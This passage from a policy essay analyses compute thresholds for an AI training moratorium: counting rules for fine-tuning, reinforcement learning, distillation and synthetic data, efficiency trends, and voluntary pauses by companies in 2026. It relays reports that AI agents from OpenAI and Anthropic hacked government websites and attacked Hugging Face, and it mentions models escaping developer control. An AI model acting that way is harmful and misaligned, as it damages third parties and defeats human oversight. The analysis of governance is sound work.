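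The gap between 10^24 FLOP and those models is smaller than it looks. MIRI imagines the treaty taking effect one to two years after it chose this number, and it cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. A developer who used 10^24 FLOP when the treaty took effect could therefore match a model that took between 3 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP when MIRI chose the number. That is the level of compute used to train DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. MIRI suspects that the compute needed is falling even faster than the estimate.

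MIRI calls the result "a gamble" because it is betting that nobody can train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using the methods and data that exist when the treaty begins. Inspectors would check that runs above 10^22 FLOP use only approved methods, but nobody would examine smaller runs, so MIRI is also betting that secret research won't make 10^22 FLOP enough to train one.

A higher limit would be easier to check, because a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000. MIRI chose to give this consideration little weight. It made sure, however, that hobbyists would not accidentally cross its lower limit of 10^22 FLOP, which would take about a week to reach on 16 H100s worth about $500,000 in 2025.

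This reasoning supports a limit somewhere below the frontier, but 5 × 10^23 or 2 × 10^24 would fit it about as well as 10^24. MIRI says it isn't tied to its numbers, and *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes its quantities as guesses. A partly arbitrary limit can still work, as speed limits do. But a guess is harder to defend to a developer whose training run it forbids, and negotiators who think the danger is further away could use the same reasoning to justify a limit of 10^26.

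Both versions set the same compute thresholds, but the later draft has stricter rules for the middle band, between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The earlier version let a developer begin a run in this band if the international agency had not responded within 30 days, whereas the later draft requires the developer to wait for the inspectors' written approval.

### Models already above the line

Because the limit is below the frontier, dozens of models in use exceed it. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using these models, and even train them a little further under a separate, lower limit. They would allow this because the developers of many such models have released the parameters openly, and nobody can take them back.

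The best AI that anyone could legally use would then be a model from before the treaty. A company that already had such a model could keep selling it, but a newcomer could not train an equally capable one without an exemption or a much more efficient method. The same restriction would apply to anyone who wanted to replace an old model with an equally capable but safer one.

Scher and colleagues cite older treaties that set limits below what states already possessed. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the displacement of warships and required the naval powers to scrap dozens of them. The comparison fits Miotti's draft better than the MIRI draft. Miotti would prohibit developing, possessing or using systems above 10^24 FLOP, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw GPT-4. The MIRI draft would let everyone keep existing models but prohibit training new ones above its limit.

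The exemption depends on MIRI's judgement that existing models are not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. A limit on new training would not stop anyone from running a model that has already been trained. Scher and colleagues write that if somebody trains a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by being run, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training, and with more invasive measures.

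### Compute as a filter and as a verdict

Heim and Koessler propose using compute only as an initial filter. Evaluations of the models it picks out would then determine which safety measures the developer has to take. They point to similar filters in other fields. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level before it starts a full ecological risk assessment. The EU requires online platforms to assess the risks they pose to society once they have 45 million monthly users in the Union.

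They would allow compute alone to trigger some precautions, such as protecting a model against theft, provided the developer can drop them if the model turns out to be harmless. They also accept duties that can't be dropped later if the threshold is so high that only a few rich companies have to comply. A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP meets neither condition, since a forbidden run leaves no model to test and MIRI estimates that a run of that size costs only around a million dollars.

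Those who favor prohibiting training above a compute limit reply that the second stage comes too late, because an evaluation needs a trained model. MIRI argues that a dangerous model may be impossible to contain once it exists. Whether this is convincing depends on the kind of harm one expects. The two-stage approach works if the main worry is misuse by customers, since the developer can train and test a model without releasing it. But the decision has to come before training, when there is no model to evaluate, if the worry is that a model may escape its developer's control during testing or be stolen.

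Al Ramiah and colleagues add that evaluations for dangerous capabilities can't find failures that nobody has thought of. They would therefore use compute as the trigger and use evaluations to adjust the threshold over time. They are right about unknown failures, but this favours compute less than they suggest, because a count of operations doesn't reveal those failures either. A compute limit protects against them only if it is low enough to exclude the models that might have them, and a limit that low would also restrict developers of harmless models.

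Miotti criticises voluntary company policies because they let development continue until a test finds a danger. He wants developers to show in advance that a system is safe, as builders of nuclear plants must, and *Taking control* applies this requirement to systems between his two thresholds. But Miotti concedes that AI experts do not know how to show that a system is safe. If regulators enforced the requirement strictly, it would amount to a ban until somebody worked out how. Under the lower threshold in his treaty draft, that ban would begin at 10^21 FLOP, a thousandth of the official limit.

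Researchers outside the moratorium debate also disagree about compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds no consensus in the literature. Some authors favour thresholds if regulators design them well, others think compute is too poor a proxy for risk to use at all, and a third group would accept it alongside more direct measures of risk. *Beyond Training* (2026) takes a position close to Heim and Koessler's, treating compute as a useful first screen for capable models. It also reports that none of the existing compute-based rules it examined imposes a duty on running a model after training.

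The draft by Scher and colleagues uses compute as a filter in its middle band and as the sole basis for a ban above it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* suggests combining compute with evaluation results as a possible improvement. This could make the filter more accurate, but not the ban, because the developer has only the compute figure before training. The closest substitute would be to evaluate earlier or smaller models and infer what the next one will be able to do, but MIRI doubts that anyone can yet do this reliably.

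## Deciding what counts as a training run

A limit of 10^24 FLOP means little until the parties agree which operations count toward it. A developer may start from an older model's parameters, train on text generated by another model, and run dozens of experiments that it discards. The same model can be well under the limit or well over it, depending on how much of this work the rule includes.

What counts as a training run mattered less when pretraining accounted for nearly all of a model's compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) states that fine-tuning typically took less than 1% as much compute as pretraining. Reinforcement learning has changed this. Epoch AI found in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model, and that more of its gain came from post-training. A ban on exceeding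 GPT-4.5's total training compute would therefore probably have allowed GPT-5. MIRI concedes that researchers know much less about how compute improves a model in post-training than in pretraining, and that the method of counting compute still needs work.

### Fine-tuning an old model

Fine-tuning can make a model much better at a narrow task such as mathematics, usually with little effect on its general ability. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an exception, a method that greatly improved performance with 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining compute.

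If the limit counts only the new operations, a developer can take a model just under the limit and give it almost as much training again. If it counts the old operations too, nobody may fine-tune a model that is already above the limit, even to make it refuse criminal requests. Counting both would also affect many people, since the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone at the end of 2024.

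The allowance for old models comes from a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on any post-training run, which appears in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) and in *Article IV* on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. For DeepSeek-R1, this is 2.5% of the original compute, which is plenty for most fine-tuning but too little to repeat much of the pretraining.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties under the AI Act if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for models with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for others. The Commission says in its *General FAQ* that modifiers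 will reach this level only in exceptional circumstances.

The one-third rule doesn't apply to the original developer, as the law firm Orrick points out in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission treats everything that developer does after the start of the main pretraining run as work on the same model, so the compute is added to that model's total. California's SB 53 also adds the compute from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to that of the original run.

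The Commission chose a proportion because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute. That is fair to modifiers, but it would work badly for a moratorium because the permitted compute grows with the model. The largest models, which are the most likely to be dangerous, would get the most room for improvement. A third of DeepSeek-R1's compute, for example, is about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, thirteen times MIRI's allowance.

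Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. They looked for the smallest amount of extra training that reliably improves a model. Test results vary by about 1% from run to run, so they required a 2% fall in prediction error. In the scaling law they used, error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15, which gives:

Compute needed ÷ original compute = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

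They rounded the 14.4% increase up to 15%. The calculation is sound for more training of the same kind, but it is of little use for reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

### Reinforcement learning

Only the last step of reinforcement learning, adjusting the parameters, changes the model. The model's earlier attempts at tasks can use most of the compute, and a developer who counts only the adjustment leaves them out.

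Suppose a model writes 100 answers of equal length and then trains on the best ten. Writing takes about two operations per parameter per token, and training takes about six. Writing the 100 answers therefore uses 200 units of compute and training on the best ten uses 60, so a narrow count that includes only training covers about 23% of the total.

The Commission uses both counts. To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, the developer must include all compute that contributed to its capabilities. For other models, the developer includes only compute that directly contributed to changing the parameters. The developer does not have to include the training of a separate reward model, which scores the attempts, in either case.

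If a company trains on its customers' conversations, the broad count could add months of ordinary commercial use to the total, because the computing that produced the model's replies contributed to the next version. A treaty could reasonably count the outputs a developer generates for training and exclude replies to customers, although a developer might then pose as its own customer.

### Small updates that add up

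A developer might pretrain a base model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP, below MIRI's general limit of 10^24, and then improve it in five stages of reinforcement learning that use 6 × 10^22 FLOP each. Every stage is below the post-training limit of 10^23, but together they use 3 × 10^23. Whether the developer has complied depends on which of three counting rules the treaty adopts.

| Counting rule | Limit (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) | Result |
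|---|---|---|---|
| Each stage separately | 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 every time | All five stages allowed |
| All post-training together | 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^23 at stage 2 | Only stage 1 allowed |
| All training since the model began | 10^24 | 1.04 × 10^24 at stage 4 | Stages 1 to 3 allowed |

These figures include both the attempts and the adjustments. If the developer counted only the adjustments, and each stage had the same proportions as the example with 100 answers, the five stages would total about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, and all three rules would allow all five.

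The Commission accepts any estimate of training compute that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. The true total after stage 5 is 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, so a developer could report 8.5 × 10^23 and stay within that margin.

Article IV has no rule for adding successive runs together. Each of the five stages exceeds 10^22 FLOP, so the developer would have to report them all, and the inspectors could refuse the later ones. But a developer who divided the same work into a little over thirty stages would not have to report any of them.

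California's vetoed bill SB 1047 had a similar gap. As Pistillo and Villalobos read it, fine-tuning counted only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and the starting model had used more than 10^26. A developer who started with a model trained using 10^25 operations could have kept fine-tuning it without ever reaching the threshold. The 15% rule that Pistillo and Villalobos propose avoids this because it applies to fine-tuning "in one instance or in the aggregate".

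For new models, adding up all training since the model began seems the best of the three rules, because developers could not avoid the threshold by splitting the work into separate runs. Each model's total would have to include the total of the model whose parameters it started from. Two versions developed separately from the same base would each count the base's total plus their own later training. If the developer merged them, it would add up everything that went into both, as the Commission already requires. Models from before the treaty would still need MIRI's separate allowance, which would also be counted cumulatively.

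A company that updates its model every week will eventually use up any such allowance, and after that it can't correct a safety fault. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would exempt work that only reduces risks to society. They admit that developers may present ordinary improvements as safety work, and would make each developer justify the exemption in a report that auditors can check.

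### Distillation

In distillation, a new model (the student) learns from the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). The student gains much of the teacher's ability without repeating its training. Pistillo and Villalobos found that the best distilled models in one comparison matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. Training MiniMA, a small distilled model, took a fiftieth of the compute used to train its teacher, LLaMA2-7B.

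A rule that leaves out the training of a teacher model makes the models trained on its outputs look far cheaper than they were. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained partly on the outputs of the more powerful DeepSeek-R1. The widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 excludes the cost of training R1.

The teacher may also be a model that the public never sees. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relayed an unconfirmed report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus but not released it. According to the report, Anthropic used the model to generate data and reward signals for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

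Casper and colleagues want developers who distill a model to count the compute used to train its teacher. The Commission included this in a draft but left it out of the final guidelines. Pistillo and Villalobos instead suggest adjusting the student's compute upward, assuming that distillation cuts the compute needed by up to a factor of ten. A student trained with 2 × 10^23 FLOP could then count as 2 × 10^24. This adjustment is easy to apply, but the savings they report vary so much that any single factor would be wrong for many models.

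Distillation is a smaller problem for a ban on new capabilities than for a reporting rule. A student rarely surpasses its teacher by imitation alone, and a teacher from before the treaty is already in use. Adding all of such a teacher's training compute to the student's total would also forbid a small medical model that learned from a few thousand of the teacher's answers. But distillation may open its most serious gap in a moratorium when a student nearly matches its teacher after 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of MIRI's general limit. The developer could use the rest for reinforcement learning and end up with a model better than the teacher.

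### Synthetic data

Developers also train on material that a model has written for the purpose, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. The Commission counts the operations used to write this material, unless it is publicly available. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps ten, the developer has to count the operations used to write all 100.

The Commission exempts public synthetic data because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. The exemption is sensible, since the web now contains so much AI-written text that few developers could avoid it. But a developer can exploit the exemption by publishing its synthetic data before training on it. Casper and colleagues also exempt open resources, except those the developer released recently, for example in the six months before the project began. Applying the same exception to synthetic data would catch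 most of these attempts.

One dataset can be used to train several models. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026), a study of the energy used in distillation, generated each dataset once with the teacher and reused it for students of different sizes. Suppose generating a dataset takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and the developer trains three students on it with 5 × 10^23 each. Counting the dataset's full compute toward each student puts all three at 1.1 × 10^24, above MIRI's limit, while splitting it equally among them puts each at 7 × 10^23, below the limit. A moratorium should count the full amount toward each student, because otherwise a developer could bring a forbidden model under the limit by training two more on the same data.

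Even a careful count of the operations used to generate training data is a poor measure of how much the data helped. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (2024) compared data from a stronger model with data from a weaker one that needs less compute per sample, using the same total compute to generate each set. Models trained on the weaker model's data did better, even though both sets would add the same number of operations to a developer's total.

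### Discarded experiments

Before a large run, developers usually test many designs and settings on smaller models. These trials contribute to the final model through what the researchers learn from them. The Commission therefore does not count exploratory research or failed experiments. It also excludes evaluations.

Casper and colleagues would count all the resources a project uses to develop the final system, including those used on versions the developer abandons. They worry that developers will otherwise describe large parts of a project as experiments. Their approach makes sense when the discarded work consists of copies of the model. A developer who trains ten copies and keeps the best has used the other nine to get a better model, much as it would by generating 100 samples and keeping ten.

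The broad count works badly for ordinary research. Twenty trials of 4 × 10^22 FLOP and a final run of 5 × 10^23 add up to 1.3 × 10^24, which is over the 10^24 limit, so the rule would forbid a model whose final run used half the permitted compute. It is also unclear which model's total should include the compute used to make a discovery that improves every later model. A university could exceed the limit through hundreds of unrelated student projects.

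The broad count is easier to check, however. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which proposes a role for cloud companies in AI regulation, points out that a customer's total compute use is an upper bound on the compute used by any single job. If a customer has used less than 10^24 FLOP in total, the cloud company can confirm that the customer did not exceed the limit on its servers, without knowing what any of the jobs were. Only customers above that total would have to explain how they divided their compute among jobs.

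### Joint work by several firms

Two firms could each do part of a model's training without either exceeding the limit. Casper and colleagues treat firms in a formal partnership as one developer, which prevents them from avoiding the limit by dividing a project between them. Under the European rules, a consortium's coordinator is usually responsible for the model, but the Commission decides case by case.

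Firms can combine their compute without a partnership if one of them publishes its model. Suppose one firm releases a model trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and another trains it further with the same amount. Casper and colleagues exempt the compute used to train free open models, on the grounds that anyone can already use them. Their principles are for regulation in general, and they take no position on what a threshold should trigger. In a moratorium, the exemption would allow the second firm to end up with a model trained with 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP in total. MIRI's post-training limit would stop the second firm from adding that much compute in one step, but it wouldn't stop different firms from adding it in a long series of smaller steps. The Commission's one-third rule has the same weakness, because it compares one modification at a time with the original model.

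Under the rule of descent, a model's training total would carry over when another firm trained it further. Every published model would therefore need a reliable record of its training, and a small company could break the law because an earlier developer understated the total. A treaty could excuse a company that relied on a certified record and did only a little training of its own.

### Inference compute

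A trained model can often give better answers if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and chooses the best. No definition of training considered here covers this extra inference compute, because it doesn't change the model's parameters. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times as much inference compute can usually make up for a 100-fold cut in training compute. In mathematics and coding, they estimate that 100,000 to 1 million times as much inference compute can make up for a 1,000- to 10,000-fold cut.

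By the first estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26 FLOP on some tasks if the user paid for extra computing on each answer. Most users would not pay that much, but a developer might if the answers were research ideas or training data for another model.

Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators account for inference compute when they calculate thresholds. This would be hard in a ban on training, because inference happens after training and the amount varies with each question. The developer can't know in advance how long users will let the model reason, and can't control this if it has published the parameters. Regulators could assume heavy use and lower the training limit a hundredfold, but MIRI's ban would then start at 10^22 FLOP and forbid much harmless work.

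### What the companies paused in 2026

Three voluntary pauses in 2026 show how the wording of a pause determines what it covers. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, it also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. As worded, the pause did not cover pretraining, evaluation or use of the models. Whether it covered a training run also depended on the run's purpose. OpenAI knew that purpose, but an outsider could hardly check it, because the same run may serve both research and a future product.

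In September OpenAI went much further. The Press Trust of India quoted its decision to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. OpenAI later shortened this to a pause in training and evaluation. The September wording covers more than a limit on training would, with good reason, because an AI agent can do damage through its tools while its parameters stay the same. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) relays reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked government websites and attacked Hugging Face. But "most capable" is as vague as "more powerful than GPT-4", and only OpenAI could decide which models it meant.

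Anthropic delayed a different stage, pretraining. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted time to protect its models against theft and align them better with human values, and that it moved staff from its pretraining, reinforcement-learning and inference teams to safety work. Amodei opposes a general moratorium, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

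A delay in pretraining does not affect models that have already passed that stage. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, with improvements in coding and reasoning. Anthropic separately postponed the general release of some advanced models and restricted internal use of one. As worded, Anthropic's pretraining delay and OpenAI's August pause in reinforcement learning would each have permitted the training that the other ruled out.

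Anthropic's smaller research projects continued. UA.News reports that Amodei expected them to make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. A treaty with the same exception would need a maximum size for these projects and a rule on whether to add their sizes together.

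## Adjusting the limit as training becomes more efficient

Even if every party counts operations the same way, a limit of 10^24 FLOP allows more capable models each year, because training methods and data keep improving.

Researchers describe this in terms of effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as:

Effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

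The efficiency gain is the factor by which new methods and data have reduced the compute needed for a given capability since a reference date. If that compute falls to a third in a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP produces a model that would have taken 3 × 10^24 FLOP a year earlier. A fixed limit therefore permits three times as much effective compute at the end of that year as at the start.

### Estimates of the yearly gain

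The best-known estimate is that training becomes about three times as efficient each year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. It fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each token of data is worth more every year, and calculated how fast that worth must have grown to explain the fall in prediction error. The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every 8.4 months, so efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.7 a year. The 95% interval for the halving time was 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to yearly factors of 6.3 to 1.8. Epoch AI gives a much wider interval for the yearly factor, 1.5 to 64, from updated data.

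That estimate covers only pretraining. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability more broadly, by combining the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method. To separate the effect of efficiency from the effect of compute, they assumed:

Capability = k × log(training compute) + b

In this equation, k is how strongly capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of a model's methods and data. They estimated k from 12 of Meta's Llama models, used it to calculate b for the other models, and measured how fast b rose over time. Their main result is a gain of about six times a year, with 95% intervals from 2 to 50 times across model families.

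MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher figures, from 16 to 60 times a year. MIRI used a series of capability levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level, it fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The compute required fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on an average that MIRI weighted subjectively. The rates for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, because some lines rest on only a few models. MIRI expected about 20-fold progress over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

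### Why the estimates differ

The two later studies include some gains from post-training, which the 2024 study leaves out. They also use benchmark scores, which a developer can raise by tuning a model without improving it as much at real work.

A bigger difference is that MIRI measured catch-up, which is how quickly somebody can reach an existing capability with less compute. Developers who are catching up know that the capability is possible, may be able to copy the leader's methods, and can train on the leader's outputs. Progress at the frontier, by contrast, means getting beyond the best existing model with the same compute. Distillation doesn't help with that, because there is no stronger model to learn from. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models from their main analysis, while MIRI deliberately included them.

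In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that two of the models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so any later model would look efficient by comparison. MIRI repeated the analysis without them, and the average estimate of progress fell from 57× to 44× per year, while the median stayed at 16×. The critic withdrew the claim that these models were driving the results but still thought the method was unreliable. Even so, the critic expected the compute needed to match one recent DeepSeek model's score to fall about 13-fold in a year.

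*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three lower estimates, all of which put the gain at a factor of about 3 to 4 a year. They agree less than they seem to, because one covers only pretraining, one is a guess by Dario Amodei, and one is based on the falling price of using models.

All of these studies have limited data because companies often keep their training compute secret. The main analysis by Ho, Denain and colleagues depends heavily on those 12 Llama models. Epoch AI also describes a criticism of the assumption that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Correcting that assumption could make the estimated growth up to nine times slower. The author's best guess, which includes post-training, is about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. A treaty drafter can reasonably assume a gain of several times a year, but has little basis for choosing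 between 3 and 20.

### How long a limit of 10^24 would hold

Suppose a capability first took 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Before a developer can reach it under a limit of 10^24, the compute needed has to fall by a factor of 20. If it falls r-fold each year, the wait is:

Years = log(20) ÷ log(r)

The last column of the table gives the wait for a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP, for which the factor is 100.

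| Yearly gain | Source of the estimate | Years to fall from 2 × 10^25 to 10^24 | Years to fall from 10^26 to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 6 times | Ho, Denain and colleagues | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 0.7 | 1.1 |

The fall in the compute needed for a capability is counted from when somebody first reaches it, which may be well before the treaty takes effect. By the Epoch AI estimates given earlier, Phi-4 beat GPT-4's score 21 months later with 9.3 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twenty-third of the compute. This gives a rough check on the rate, a fall by a factor of about 6 a year. But it compares only one pair of models, and synthetic data from other models may explain much of Phi-4's efficiency.

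A new model that matches GPT-4 does little harm if everyone may keep using GPT-4 anyway. The danger is that training becomes so efficient that developers can stay under the limit and still reach capabilities no model had before the treaty. MIRI hopes that the dangerous level is above the best existing models. For someone who mainly fears job losses and wants no further progress, the limit fails as soon as a permitted model surpasses the best model from before the treaty.

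The calculation's main assumption is that efficiency keeps improving at the same rate during a pause. Progress might slow, because some of the past gains depended on larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In its experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If important innovations are worth more in larger runs, some of the measured progress came from scaling up old ideas, and a cap on training would stop that part of the progress. But the largest of these experiments used 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of MIRI's limit, so the pattern may not hold for runs near the limit.

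There is also evidence that efficiency would keep improving. Epoch AI notes that models recently improved over a year in which training compute grew little, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Companies barred from training larger models would have more reason to assign researchers to efficiency. Catch-up could stay fast for a while, because developers could still use the best models from before the treaty to train new ones. Once the new models matched them, developers would have no stronger model to train with, and the 16-fold and 60-fold rates would probably no longer apply.

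### A scheduled reduction

The simplest remedy is to write a falling limit into the treaty. If the drafters expect training efficiency to triple each year, the limit would start at 10^24 FLOP and fall to 3.3 × 10^23 after one year, 1.1 × 10^23 after two and 3.7 × 10^22 after three. Developers would know the limit years in advance.

If the limit fell on a fixed schedule, developers would know it in advance, but the drafters would have to guess how fast efficiency would improve. Suppose the limit falls threefold a year while efficiency improves 16-fold a year. After two years, the permitted effective compute would be about 28 times what it was at the start. If the limit instead fell 16-fold a year and efficiency improved threefold, the permitted effective compute would drop to about 1/28 of its starting level, and the ban would stop a great deal of harmless work.

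As the limit falls, it also affects smaller developers. If it fell threefold a year, it would take a little over four years to reach 10^22 FLOP, an amount of training that 16 H100 chips could easily complete. Inspectors would also have to monitor smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues exempt groups of up to 16 H100s from monitoring, but after two years of threefold reductions the equivalent exemption would cover fewer than two. They warn that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, and doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

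Political pressure would be strongest while governments negotiated the schedule for lowering the limit. Later, a government that wanted a looser schedule would have to persuade the others to change the treaty, and the limit would keep falling while they argued.

### Revision by a technical body

Experts could instead adjust the limit as evidence comes in. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest regularly convening a panel to revise it, and point out that the EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission update the Act's compute threshold without full parliamentary approval. Heim and Koessler would raise a threshold if regulators learned that the models it covers pose little risk.

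Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the technical body would learn from evaluations of models from monitored training runs whether the same compute was producing more capable models than before. The head of the body could also use the thirty-day emergency power to respond immediately to a sudden breakthrough.

Revising the limit is less predictable than lowering it on a schedule. A company might spend months preparing a run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP and then find that the limit had fallen to 5 × 10^23. The treaty could protect runs that inspectors had already approved, but this would let a few go ahead under the old limit. Small developers would find it harder than large ones to keep up with the changes or argue their case before the panel, although the panel could grant exemptions for harmless work.

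This remedy leaves the most room for political pressure, because every revision is a fresh decision. The draft makes this worse by letting either the United States or China veto a permanent reduction. As training becomes more efficient, the same limit allows stronger models, so a government that wanted a looser limit would only have to refuse to lower it. Drafters could reverse this by making the limit fall automatically each year unless both countries agreed to stop it. Either country could then insist on the reduction, and the technical body could still propose a different rate.

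### A limit relative to the frontier

A treaty could also tie the limit to the most efficient existing model at a chosen level of capability. For example, it could forbid runs that use more than half the compute of the smallest run known to have matched GPT-4. Phi-4 would then have brought the limit down to about 4.7 × 10^23 FLOP or lower. A limit set at a tenth of the compute of the largest existing run would not fall as training became more efficient, because the largest run would stay the same size for as long as the ban held.

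A limit of this kind follows actual progress, so nobody has to forecast it. But each developer's limit would depend on what other developers had just achieved, which would make planning difficult. The underlying data are also very noisy. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. An automatic formula could have cut everyone's limit to a fifth in that month, although the gap may only mean that Grok 4 was inefficient. Errors in the data would also affect the limit. According to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an early version of the analysis gave an efficiency gain of 200 times a year because the database had the wrong compute figures for a couple of models.

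Small developers would suffer whenever a well-funded laboratory found a more efficient method, because the limit would fall for everybody while only that laboratory knew how to train a good model within it. Companies would also have a reason to hide efficient models. The formula would give officials less discretion over the limit, but governments would still argue about which benchmarks to use and whose compute figures to believe.

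A related option is to set the limit in effective compute, which Heim and Koessler consider a better proxy for risk than training compute but much harder to measure. A developer would have to show how efficient its methods were compared with those of the reference year, probably by training a series of smaller models with each set of methods. An inspector would then have to repeat the tests or trust the developer's result.

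### Restricting the research

Scher and colleagues would try to slow the efficiency gains themselves. Their draft restricts research that would significantly improve general-purpose AI or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed to train it. It also restricts research on better AI chips and on training methods designed to evade the limits. A division of the technical body would classify this research as either "controlled", which governments would have to monitor, or "banned", which they would have to prohibit anyone from carrying out, funding, teaching or publishing. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or robots for particular tasks, would remain legal. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list.

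They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea but give three reasons for doing it here. Steady gains in training efficiency would force inspectors to monitor ever-smaller groups of chips. A sudden advance, like the transformer, could come with little warning. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed about 7-fold, or around two years' worth of ordinary progress. And approaches to AI other than deep learning might need far less compute than any current limit allows.

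If the restrictions worked even partly, the limit would remain effective for much longer. If training efficiency grew by a factor of 1.2 a year instead of 3, the compute needed to reach a given capability would take about 16 years to fall from 2 × 10^25 FLOP to below 10^24 FLOP, instead of 2.7 years.

To enforce the restrictions, the United States and China would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies would notice a large secret project, but concede that a few researchers using common hardware could be much harder to find.

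The approved list might also miss much of the improvement that comes from better data. The draft controls methods of selecting and generating data, and MIRI says the agreement would limit improvements in data quality "to some extent". But a company that pays mathematicians to write better worked solutions is using an old technique with better material, and a ban on research might not stop it.

This remedy is fairly predictable for developers, since the compute limit and the list of techniques can stay the same for years. It is much less predictable for researchers, who often can't tell before an experiment whether it will greatly reduce the compute needed. In Kaplow's terms, the limit remains a rule, while the restriction on research is a standard. The restriction would heavily burden university groups that study efficiency because they can't afford large training runs.

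Political pressure would shift from the number to how research is classified, with companies arguing that their work was for a specific application. Governments could also misuse the power to track researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, but think uncontrolled development of superintelligence carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule. They cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent for the secrecy involved. It makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment somebody creates it, even outside government. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against a publication that planned to reveal how the hydrogen bomb works.

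### Hooker's objection to fixed thresholds

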